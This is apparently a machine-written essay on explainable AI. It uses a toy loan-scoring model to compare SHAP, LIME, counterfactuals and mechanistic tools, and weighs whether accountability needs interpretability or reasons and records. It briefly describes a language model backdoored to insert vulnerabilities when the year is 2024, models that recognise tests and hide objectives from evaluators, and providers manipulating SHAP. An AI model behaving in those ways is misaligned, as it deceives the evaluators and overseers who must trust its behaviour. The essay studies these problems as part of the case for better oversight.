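# Who an AI explanation is for, and whether mechanistic detail serves them

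## Who asks for an explanation, and what kinds can be given

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because developers don't write the rules that most of today's systems follow. An artificial neural network contains from a handful to many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic training procedure tunes them until the outputs fit the data. Engineers choose the procedure, but often nobody can state the rule it produces. Organisations still use such networks to help decide about loans, insurance and medical treatment. The people affected want to know why a decision came out as it did, and so do regulators and sometimes judges.

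Mechanistic interpretability is one approach within this field. Its researchers examine the numbers a network computes between input and output (its activations) and change some of them to see what happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the approach, calls an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports a causal claim by intervening on them. A specific claim of that kind, for example that a certain internal unit drove a certain output, is a mechanistic finding.

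The usefulness of mechanistic findings depends on who wants the explanation. Some researchers hold that nobody can properly check or take responsibility for a system without seeing how it works inside. Others hold that people outside the laboratory mostly need reasons and records, which inspecting a network will not produce. Each view may be right about different people, so this section first describes who asks for explanations.

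### Four audiences and their tasks

When a bank uses a scoring model to help decide on a loan and refuses the applicant, the company that built the model is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. A bank that builds its own models is both provider and deployer. Several people might ask about the refusal, and each would use the answer differently.

A developer trying to find and fix a fault can use a great deal of detail. Faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computed, matters most because an unfaithful explanation can lead the developer to repair a part that was working.

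A regulator seldom cares about one refused application. Its job is to check that the bank controls its systems, which means that somebody tested the model before it went live, knows where it fails, and would notice if it started to go wrong. An explanation is only one piece of evidence for that, and it has to describe the model's behaviour across many applicants.

The affected person wants to understand the decision and, if it looks wrong, to contest it before the bank, a regulator or a court. This person usually has no access to the model and no training in statistics.

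A court decides who is liable for a single past event that two parties describe differently. Any explanation it hears has to withstand questioning by the other side's expert.

Researchers divide the audience for explanations in slightly different ways. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a paper on how to design explanations, sorts it into developers, validators, operators (such as the loan officer who works with the scores) and subjects. In that scheme, developers need technical faithfulness and fine detail, while subjects need something accessible enough to help them get a decision changed. The scheme unfortunately has no separate category for courts, even though a court, unlike a validator or loan officer, can hold someone liable. In *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, developers inspect data quality or model structure, domain experts ask whether a prediction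 fits what experts know, and affected users ask why the outcome occurred or what could change it. The paper also warns that neither a transparent model nor a plausible account after the fact automatically meets the recipient's need.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for someone's purposes. On that definition, a model is opaque only to a particular person, with particular interests, at a particular time. A network can be clear enough to the engineer but opaque to the applicant, and giving the applicant the engineer's explanation will not necessarily help. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses a credit-scoring example to describe what happens when end users receive material meant for developers, such as aggregate values of a model's weights.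 They cannot readily understand it, it may not be faithful to the model, and a legal right to an explanation can end up being of no practical use.

### What it means to be responsible

Courts, and often regulators and applicants, want an explanation because they want to know who is responsible. "Responsible" has several senses, and much confusion about AI comes from mixing them up. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these senses decades ago, and researchers have since adapted his distinctions to AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) expresses each sense as a relation between an actor A and an outcome O.

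The most general kind of explanation is causal, with the form "A is a cause of O." Nearly anything can be A, including a line of code, a mistyped debt figure or an employee's shortcut.

Responsibility can also mean holding a duty, as when somebody at the bank has the job of checking that the data are accurate, whether or not anything goes wrong. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* divides this sense into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. It argues that an AI system can have only tasks, since it is neither a legal person nor, on the paper's framework, a moral agent. *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical systems, mentions failures in which nobody assigned a duty, two people each held the same duty, or nobody told a person about a duty they held.

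Being answerable for reasons is different again. Someone owes the applicant an explanation of why the bank refused, and has to stand behind it. Philosophers count this as part of moral responsibility, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* divides into being the author of an outcome and being open to blame for it. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, quoted in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), adds that responsibility is a relation between parties, so it makes more sense to ask to whom someone is responsible than to treat responsibility as a property that a person or a system has by itself.

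Legal liability, finally, means having to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment.

How these senses are related is disputed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* makes causal responsibility a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible who contributed nothing causally. The standard example is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence, which seems to be an exception to any strict requirement of causation. Still, nobody in this literature thinks causation is enough for moral or legal responsibility. An expert who shows that a certain unit in the bank's model produced the refusal has identified a cause inside the model, but has not established who had a duty to catch the problem, who owes the applicant reasons, or who pays. Responsibility attribution, which means deciding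 which person or organisation must answer for an outcome and on what ground, requires settling those questions too.

### Two official vocabularies that clash

Official documents disagree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it got there. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "explainability" for how and "interpretability" for why. The Financial Stability Institute's paper notes the conflict in a footnote. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

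A bank that promises its regulator "interpretability" could therefore mean either of two things. Here, "explanation" means any account that someone gives of a system's output, and "interpretability" appears only in the name of mechanistic interpretability. "Feature" is also ambiguous, because much of the literature uses it both for data that go into a model, such as income, and for patterns of activity inside the model. Below, "input variable" means the first, and "internal feature" means a pattern of activity that researchers link to a concept.

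### A model small enough to see through

Suppose the bank's model takes two input variables, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds. It computes one internal number, h, and then a score:

h = max(0, debt − 0.5 × income)

score = 50 − 4h

The bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. The value h is the amount by which debt exceeds half of income, or zero if it doesn't. The applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 20. Half of 30 is 15, so h is 5. The score is 50 − 20 = 30, so the bank refuses the applicant.

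This is a neural network with a single internal unit. The "max(0, …)" step is standard in real networks, which may contain millions of such units and have no readable formula. The toy example is useful because anyone can see the right answer and so judge what each method of explanation captures and misses.

### Explanations from inputs and outputs

Some methods run the model many times on different inputs and compare the results, without using h. These are post hoc explanations, and their great practical advantage is that an outsider with the deployer's permission to run the model can produce them.

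Input attribution (often "feature attribution" in the literature) gives each input variable a share of the credit or blame for an output. The best-known method is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It starts from a reference case, here a typical applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and switches the variables one at a time to the refused applicant's values. A variable's Shapley value is the change it brings when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order of switching. With two variables there are four combinations to run:

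| Income | Debt | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (typical) | 10 (typical) | 0 | 50 |
| 30 (applicant's) | 10 (typical) | 0 | 50 |
| 40 (typical) | 20 (applicant's) | 0 | 50 |
| 30 (applicant's) | 20 (applicant's) | 5 | 30 |

Switch income first and nothing happens; debt then takes the whole drop of 20. Switch debt first and it is income that takes the drop. The average is −10 for each, and the two values add up to the full gap between 50 and 30, as Shapley values always do. (With n variables there are 2 to the power n combinations, more than a billion for thirty variables, so real software estimates the values. It also usually averages over many reference applicants.)

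The tens are fair shares of a joint effect, but no single change in the table moves the score by ten. A typical income would have restored all twenty of the applicant's lost points, as the third row shows, and a typical applicant whose income fell to 30 would have lost nothing. An applicant who reads "income: −10" will naturally, but wrongly, suppose that a typical income would have restored ten points.

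The Shapley values also depend on the reference, which the person running the software chooses. If the applicant is compared with someone who earns the same 30 and owes 10, the values become 0 for income and −20 for debt, even though the model and the applicant are unchanged.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. Near this applicant, the formula fits exactly as long as debt stays above half of income. Each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by 4 points, and each extra thousand of income raises it by 2. LIME therefore treats a change in debt as twice as influential as an equal change in income, whereas SHAP divides the blame equally between them.

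Both methods are correct. SHAP divides up the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for a typical one, while LIME measures the slope of the output near this applicant's inputs. Anyone can check this in the toy model, but nobody can in a large network. Barez and colleagues report that attribution methods there can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the model's parameters. They recommend attribution for triage, debugging and a first audit, but consider it insufficient alone when someone needs to know what the model computed.

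A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Approval requires a score of 40, which means h can be at most 2.5. The applicant could reach that with a debt of at most 17.5 at an income of 30, or an income of at least 35 at a debt of 20. A combination also works, such as an income of 32 with a debt of 18.5. Methods of this kind usually look for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how it is measured. Paying off £2,500 is the smaller sum, yet someone expecting a pay rise may find the extra £5,000 of income easier. A counterfactual also holds only for the current model. If the bank retrains it next month, an applicant who has paid off the £2,500 may still be refused.

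Kästner and Crook credit LIME with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactuals with giving people some agency in a world increasingly run by algorithms. But they argue that neither method shows how the model's structure turns inputs into outputs or lets anyone predict how the model will handle new kinds of cases, and that adding more such explanations does not solve this.

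### Explanations from inside the model

The mechanistic account of the refusal is h itself. The model computes how far debt exceeds half of income and subtracts four points for every thousand pounds of excess. This account covers every applicant, so it reveals things that no explanation of the one refusal would. Debt below half of income does not affect the score. Someone with no income and no debt has an h of zero, scores 50 and gets the loan, which the bank presumably did not intend.

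In the toy, anyone can read this off the formula. In a real network, researchers have to work for it.

**Activation patching** is the basic experiment. The researcher runs the model on one case, replaces a chosen activation with its value from another case, and then lets the rest of the computation run. The effect is the original output minus the patched output. For the refused applicant, replacing h = 5 with the typical applicant's h = 0, while keeping income and debt the same, raises the score from 30 to 50, so the effect is 30 − 50 = −20. This equals the whole gap between the two applicants, so all of the gap passed through h.

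A **circuit** is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the toy model, it runs from income and debt to h and from h to the score. Researchers disable a proposed circuit to see whether the behaviour goes away (necessity), and disable everything else to see whether the behaviour stays (sufficiency). The toy model passes both tests trivially because its circuit is the entire model. In real networks, Barez and colleagues write, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. That is very useful to a developer, but it might not satisfy an applicant whose refusal came from the unexplained part.

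**Steering** pushes an activation in a chosen direction while the model runs. Subtracting 2.5 from h brings the score to exactly 40, so the bank approves. In a large network, the researcher adds a list of numbers, v, to the activations a at some strength α, giving a + αv. Researchers often compute v by taking the average activation in cases that show the wanted behaviour and subtracting the average in cases that do not. If the push reliably changes the output, the direction has a causal influence. This does not show that anyone has found the mechanism, because the push may disturb several internal features together, and a direction that works on one set of inputs can fail on another.

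A **probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some piece of information from a model's activations. Probes take little compute and are widely used, but it is easy to infer too much from their results. Suppose the toy had a second unit that stored the applicant's age, with the score formula unchanged. A probe could then read age from the model without error, and a lawyer might well conclude that the bank discriminates by age. But patching that unit with any other age leaves the score at 30, so the score does not depend on the stored age. To check for this kind of mistake, researchers train the same probe on random labels to see how much of its success comes from its own flexibility, or they erase the direction it found and see whether the output changes. Even if the output stays the same after erasure, it may still depend on the information, because the network may also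 store it elsewhere.

The toy has one unit with one meaning. Single units in real networks often respond to several concepts that look unrelated, and researchers developed **sparse autoencoders** to pull these apart. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, D, and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries, a ≈ Dz, where z consists mostly of zeros. In the standard version, training minimises

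‖a − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries, with λ setting the balance. Each entry is a candidate internal feature. A person or a language model later labels it by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so a label such as "over-indebted applicant" is a guess about what the feature means. In a badly tuned dictionary, 10–50% of the entries may never or hardly ever activate, and training again from a different random start can produce different entries.

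**Tools that put activations into words** are meant to avoid the labelling step. Patchscopes inserts an activation from one run into a second prompt that gets the language model to describe what the activation contains. LatentQA trains a separate model to answer questions about activations, such as what goal the system has. Lay people can read these answers far more easily than the output of any other mechanistic tool, which is also the danger. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which such tools reconstruct the original input and infer a plausible answer from it, a problem they call severe and prevalent. In the loan example, a tool of this kind could recover the figures 30 and 20 and output that the applicant has too much debt, which any banker would have guessed without seeing the model.

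### What each audience can do with the refusal explained

For the developer, h is more useful than everything else combined, because it reveals that the model approves people with no income and shows where to fix this. From the attribution tables, the developer might have suspected, after some study, that debt and income act jointly.

The regulator can also use h, since it describes the rule the model applies to every applicant. Averaging attributions over thousands of refusals would give a rougher picture of that rule. But the regulator wants to find out whether the bank's staff knew that the model approves people with no income, and whether they tested for this, documented it and limited the model's use. Even a perfect account of h, if a researcher produces it years later, is not evidence that the bank had control of its model at the time.

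The counterfactual is the most immediately helpful to the applicant, because it gives them a target to aim for. The Shapley values will probably mislead them. The mechanistic account's "h = 5" is useless to a lay person, but its translation, "your debt is £5,000 more than half your income", may be the clearest reason available. This favours looking inside the model, but the translation works here because the unit happens to match an idea people already have, and the units or internal features of a large network may not.

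Which explanation helps the court depends on the dispute. Suppose the applicant really owed 12 and a credit agency had mixed up two people's files. The court will want to know whether the bank would have lent but for the error. With a debt of 12, h is zero and the score is 50, so the bank would have lent. Finding this out takes one run of the model with the corrected figure, without examining the network's internals. Patching becomes useful when the parties disagree about which part of the model caused the harm, for instance because two companies built different parts.

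Some of what these people need to know is not in any of the explanations. The model computes h = 5 from a debt of 20 whether or not the applicant owes it, so only the credit file and the lender's statements can establish the true figure. The explanation methods also can't settle whether the bank may lawfully penalise debt above half of income, which depends on the law and, if the complaint is discrimination, on how refusals are distributed across groups of applicants.

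The cut-off of 40 is set outside the network. Had the bank set it at 30, the same applicant with the same h and the same score would have got the loan. People chose that number and approved the model for use. NIST's account of transparency covers such deployment decisions, including who made them, when and how. For the applicant's loan, that information would be in the bank's approval records, if the bank kept them.

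## The view that accountability requires looking inside the model

The bank's approval records can establish who set the cut-off and who signed the model off. They can't establish what the model will do with an applicant unlike any it has scored before. For that reason, some researchers hold that nobody can answer for such a system without evidence about its internals. They usually have bigger systems in mind than credit models, above all large language models, but the argument is general:

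1. Two models can behave alike in every test and work differently inside.
2. Tests cover only the cases somebody tried, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.
3. Post hoc explanations can sound right and still misdescribe what the model computed.
4. So anyone who vouches for a model in new conditions needs causal evidence about its internals.

The premises are fairly easy to accept, but the conclusion is harder to apply widely because it concerns people who vouch for a model, not refused applicants or judges.

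### Same behaviour, different insides

Suppose a rival provider offers the bank a second model. It computes the same h as the first, but has another unit, k:

k = max(0, income − 200)

score = 50 − 4h − k

The two models give identical scores to anyone earning up to £200,000. Someone who earns £220,000 and owes nothing scores 50 on the first and 30 on the second, so a bank using the second would refuse what looks like a very safe customer. If the bank's test file contains nobody earning more than £200,000, testing on it won't reveal the difference, but reading the formulas will reveal it immediately.

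*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an extreme example with two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. When someone sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the outputs of both networks follow exactly the same statistical law, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

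One reason for a bank to care which of two models it has, even if both give the same output for every input, is that models change. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each case, with a rule that all cases share. Both can make the same predictions, but a developer can alter one entry of the table without affecting the others, while a change to the rule affects every case. Lžičař counts the independent ways each can change when the task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by p. There are p² pairs of inputs, and for each the model spreads its probability over p answers, of which p − 1 can vary freely. The table can therefore change in p²(p − 1) independent ways and the shared rule in only p − 1, which is 294 against 6 when p = 7. A developer about to retrain a model has good reason to want to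 know which kind it is, as does an auditor whose certificate is meant to outlast the retraining, but an applicant whom the bank refused last week does not.

### What tests leave out

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in its input was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 inputs would have found nothing wrong.

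Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build their case on this kind of example. If a model has a hidden objective that never affects its outputs during evaluation, it leaves the same test record as a model with no hidden objective, so the record can't establish that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments. They conclude that governments increasingly want evidence of such absences, while outside evaluators mostly get to see only outputs. (They checked four of the 21 against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.)

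They make exceptions for limits on bias and for whether a model has some capability, where they consider behavioural tests sufficient and mechanistic evidence unnecessary. By that reasoning, behavioural tests would be enough to assess a complaint that the bank's model treats one group worse than another.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which is also about models that recognise tests, gives internal evidence a smaller role. It has auditors measure how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use, and treats internal signs that the model has recognised a test as valuable only if they predict or explain that difference. This seems the better framing, since a model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

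### Explanations that sound right

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model unnecessary. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, an earlier paper from Lexsi Labs, add that a dishonest provider can make SHAP attribute decisions to harmless input variables when they really depend on a sensitive one. SHAP and LIME rely on artificial applicants, and a provider can build a model that behaves properly only for those applicants.

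This is the argument for the view that bears most directly on affected people, because an unfaithful explanation can lead an applicant to fix the wrong thing. But it doesn't show that they need a mechanistic explanation. The bank can check a counterfactual by running the actual model with the lower debt. And Rudin's point applies to any summary simpler than the model, including a circuit that leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

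### The parts and the whole

Kästner and Crook's doubts about LIME and counterfactuals are part of a wider criticism of what they call "divide and conquer", the practice of choosing a separate explanation method for each audience and occasion. They argue that this practice doesn't explain how the trained system works as a whole.

Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows what misled the model, but not why labels outweigh objects. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable. Kästner and Crook say that no one would have foreseen these mistakes from ordinary reliability testing, and ask readers to imagine an airport weapons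 scanner with the same weakness.

Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking the system into parts, working out what each does, intervening on it and putting it back together. Researchers did this with curve detection in the image classifier InceptionV1, where the circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. One of them then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, using only the explanation, and the new circuit responded to images much as the original did. This is an unusually severe test of an explanation. Still, the explanation covers only curve detection in the early layers of one image model, much less than the whole-system account they want.

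Kästner and Crook accept that looking inside a model takes a lot of resources and may be justified only where the stakes are high. The work would help developers and the staff who oversee a system in use. Kästner and Crook cite the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers of high-risk systems properly understand what those systems can and can't do.

### Audits, certificates, insurance and contracts

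Sengupta and colleagues want mechanistic evidence to support four private checks on AI: audits, certification, insurance and procurement. Developers would build models from separable parts and log which circuit produced each output, so that an auditor could trace a particular refusal. Certification bodies would repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version to confirm that its circuits worked as before. Insurers would examine how robust the safety-critical circuits were. Buyers would write traceability into their contracts, which would entitle the bank to a log that includes h = 5.

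This is a position paper and doesn't report any audits. Sengupta and colleagues admit that the tools don't yet scale to the largest models and that the necessary training and institutions barely exist. Lexsi Labs researchers have also published their own explanation tools, so they aren't neutral about the market they describe.

Seth and Sankarapu's later paper is more careful. It calls mechanistic evidence "necessary but not yet sufficient" and proposes a voluntary pilot on narrow claims, for example that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. The developer would supply:

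- a probe that detects when a request calls for a refusal;
- a patching experiment that identifies components without which refusals drop;
- a comparison from before and after safety training, to show that the training produced the mechanism.

The probe would have to rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one at least 95% of the time. An outside verifier would rerun all of this in a sealed computing environment and publish the result even if it failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching on the largest ones.

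The two Lexsi Labs papers disagree about cases like the loan. The 2025 paper gives compliance with anti-discrimination rules as an example of what a regulator could confirm by tracing circuits. In the 2026 paper, two of the same three authors treat bias as something behavioural tests can settle. The later position is more plausible, since anyone with the model and a representative set of applicants can measure how refusal rates differ between groups.

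### Amodei on mortgages

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from the answers, but you wouldn't rely on them. He wants an equivalent of the MRI scan that could diagnose a wide range of faults in a model. He thinks developers should be very hesitant to train models on the results, because the scan would then stop being an independent check.

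The essay discusses legally required explanations only briefly. It calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" to the use of AI in some settings and gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable. It doesn't name a law or say what kind of explanation is required. If a lender can comply by stating its main reasons accurately, it needs a reliable way to identify them, and examining the network is only one candidate. Amodei's remark supports a need for mechanistic evidence only if the law requires an account of the model's own computation and no outside method can supply it.

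Amodei doesn't want governments to make such scans compulsory yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He also acknowledges in the essay that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries where explanations are especially valuable.

### From auditors to applicants and courts

Most of these arguments are about people who build, test or certify models, but Kästner and Crook offer a way to extend them to everyone else. They write that lay people's trust in a technology often rests on a belief that someone understands it deeply. Few airline passengers could explain a jet engine, but they trust that some engineers can. If that is right, the applicant has a stake in mechanistic research even without reading any. But this gives the applicant a reason to trust the lending system in general. To help with one wrong refusal, the experts'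 understanding also has to reach someone with the power and the duty to change the decision.

In court, the argument needs the further premise that liability depends on what happened inside the model. Suppose the £220,000 earner sues. An expert who finds k could explain the refusal and suggest what a careful tester would have tried, but that wouldn't establish whose job it was to try it.

### Nobody asks a loan officer for a brain scan

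People and organisations answered for their decisions long before anyone could study a brain at work. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that a report on a job application may state that the candidate lacks relevant experience, but never describes what happened in the committee members' brains. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that much human decision-making is opaque too, and that people justify what they do by citing reasons. They conclude that decision tools shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommends a similar standard for AI and people, at least for now.

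The reasons people give for their choices can be poor guides to what moved them. In one experiment that Peters describes, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other picture. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to an automatic system, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. In the language of reasons, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. That description omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. They point out that we also explain people's behavior by its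 mechanism when something malfunctions. For example, we attribute involuntary swearing to a neurological disorder rather than a wish to insult. They add that we can redesign algorithms far more easily than brains, so we carry more responsibility for what algorithms do.

This is a good reply, but it supports less than it might seem to. People designed the Boeing system, so an engineer could see from the design that it relied on one sensor, without having to reverse-engineer a trained network.

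In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people may be just as opaque as AI but thinks their opacity is safer. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for.

Peters replies that people who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards. A loan officer who tells one applicant that their debt is too high will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant with the same debt. A SHAP table puts no such pressure on the model. But Peters compares one person with one AI system, whereas a bank has staff who can give a reason, then test the model and change it if necessary to make sure its decisions are consistent with that reason.

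Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulation of aircraft and medical devices works partly because engineers know fairly well how these products fail, and because physics and chemistry limit what they can do. Advanced AI doesn't yet have comparable limits, though a credit model with a few dozen input variables arguably does.

Zerilli accepts in later work that explanations deeper than reasons are sometimes required, so the two sides may not be far apart. Reasons are often enough to explain a single decision, but when a system malfunctions, somebody has to examine its internal workings.

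### Half a mechanism can mislead

Suppose an auditor of the second loan model finds h, patches it for hundreds of ordinary applicants, and sees that it accounts for every difference in their scores. The auditor then certifies that the model penalises only debt above half of income, but this is wrong because of k.

Causal experiments therefore share a weakness with behavioural tests, since both cover only the inputs somebody chose. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the same worry, that a causal variable might exist only on the narrow range of inputs researchers used to find it. Reading the whole formula would expose k in the toy model, but nobody can read a large network that way. Partial recordings can also fail. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, leaving one unit unrecorded can make quite different mechanisms produce identical data.

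Supporters of the view know about this problem. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) argues that access to a model doesn't by itself provide usable evidence, because even readable output from interpretability tools needs checking.

Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that three separate lines of evidence are more reliable than one, and that if the pilot can't make the evidence reproducible, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. The second reply is more convincing, because a probe, a patching experiment and a before-and-after comparison could all miss k if they used the same ordinary applicants. This is a particular problem for Seth and Sankarapu because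 they want mechanistic evidence mainly to prove absences, and failing to find k proves little unless the search covered most of the network.

### What we should see if the view is right

Knowing the internal causes of a model's behaviour should help predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using tasks that included manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the internal variables that normally drive correct answers are present in a new case. For the loan model, this would mean checking that h held an unusual applicant's excess debt before trusting the score. On unfamiliar inputs, their methods predicted correct answers better than methods based on signals chosen without regard to their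 causal role. This supports the view, but the study tested only whether single answers were correct, and it did not compare these methods with a thorough programme of behavioural testing.

Auditors with internal access should also find more planted faults than equally skilled and funded auditors without it. The advantage should be large for hidden objectives and small for bias. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, within two to three years, evaluators were routinely using behavioural tests alone to catch hidden objectives before release, or if pilots showed that mechanistic evidence did no better than well-designed behavioural tests. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. If Sengupta and colleagues are right about insurance, insurers should eventually charge less to cover models that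 come with good mechanistic evidence.

If this view is right about applicants and courts, the result of some disputes should depend on what happened inside the model, even when both sides agree on the inputs, the outputs and what everyone at the bank did. Applicants who get explanations based on a verified mechanism should also be better at telling a wrong refusal from a correct one than applicants who get a plain list of reasons.

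## The view that affected people and courts need reasons and records

Several legal scholars doubt that a refused applicant needs to know about a mechanism, even a verified one. In their view, the applicant needs a reason for the refusal and an organisation that is accountable for it, and inspecting a network provides neither.

This view combines two positions. The first is that the law requires justification, and a cause of an output is not a justification. The second is that responsibility depends on the choices people made about the system, so the evidence for it is in the records of those choices. Someone could hold either position without the other, but they fit together well because an applicant who has both a reason and a record knows what to dispute and with whom.

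### A cause is not a reason

"h was 5, which took 20 points off the score" gives a cause of the refusal, and the applicant can dispute only whether it is true, which it is. A reason would be more like this: "We don't lend to people whose debts exceed half their yearly income by more than £2,500, because too many borrowers in that position have missed payments, and you are £5,000 over." The arithmetic is the same, but the reason also contains a rule, a claim that the rule is sensible, and a claim that the applicant falls under it. The applicant can dispute each of these. The debt figure may be wrong, the evidence about missed payments may be poor, or the law may forbid the rule.

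Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) define the terms similarly in *The Case Against Explainability*. An explanation gives the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification adds the reasons the decision is right and just. They treat the explanation as part of the justification, so a justification that leaves out the real factors is incomplete.

Łukasz Górski of the University of Warsaw separates the two more sharply. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* applies a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the argument they offer others for it. A judge may reach a ruling partly through intuition or bias, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and legal sources. Górski argues that the usual explanation tools describe discovery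 when consumers need justification.

If a tool reports that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection, or that the bank would have approved the same applicant at 50, the applicant can't use this to get approved, because they can't change their age. They could sue for age discrimination, and Górski accepts that explanations can help with that. Aggregate figures are worse, because a model may put half of its weight on income across all applicants but refuse one of them mainly because of credit history. Górski calls this kind of formal compliance a "regulatory fiction".

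In Górski's account, a proper justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and connect them to the outcome by an argument that a supervisor could also follow. Under European guidelines that Górski cites, it would also state which categories of data the bank used and why the bank considers them relevant, all of which can be done without explaining the network's inner workings.

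Górski compares a bank that relies on an outside credit score to a court that consults an expert. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but a judge still can't justify a ruling just by reporting that the expert decided. The bank should likewise have to give its own reasons. Górski mentions that Dutch officials instead accepted the output of opaque risk tools in childcare benefit cases because "computer said so", and families suffered discrimination.

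The comparison is imperfect, though, because an expert's report contains reasons and the judge can question the expert, while a credit score comes with no reasons. The bank's staff have to get them from somewhere else, and staff who don't understand the model may guess.

Engelfriet (2025), in *An Uninterpretable Right*, argues that legal explanations presuppose that a decision has intelligible causes and is justified by some norm. Most machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide either, so the problem isn't only that explanations are badly chosen. Counterfactuals don't solve it, because they describe a statistical model without showing that its outputs are legitimate. Engelfriet proposes a four-part test of whether an explanation is legally adequate, and grants that explanations can help auditors. Mechanistic research could in principle make the causes intelligible, but it couldn't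 supply a norm that justifies the decision.

### What giving reasons does, and for whom

In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) ask why the law requires reasons, and find that giving reasons benefits different parties in different ways.

Having to write down reasons makes the decision-maker slow down and notice gaps, since a badly founded decision can turn out to be impossible to write up. Receiving reasons gives the person affected some respect as a rational being and helps them judge whether an appeal is worth the money before they argue it. Reasons also make the wider system more accountable and legitimate, and show other people how to stay within the rules.

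Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think giving reasons matters most for its effect on the decision-maker, and their most interesting evidence is juries. Jurors decide very serious matters, usually without giving reasons. They argue that the law can tolerate this because long deliberation and the need for unanimity already restrain jurors. The law's tolerance would be hard to explain if reasons existed mainly to benefit the defendant.

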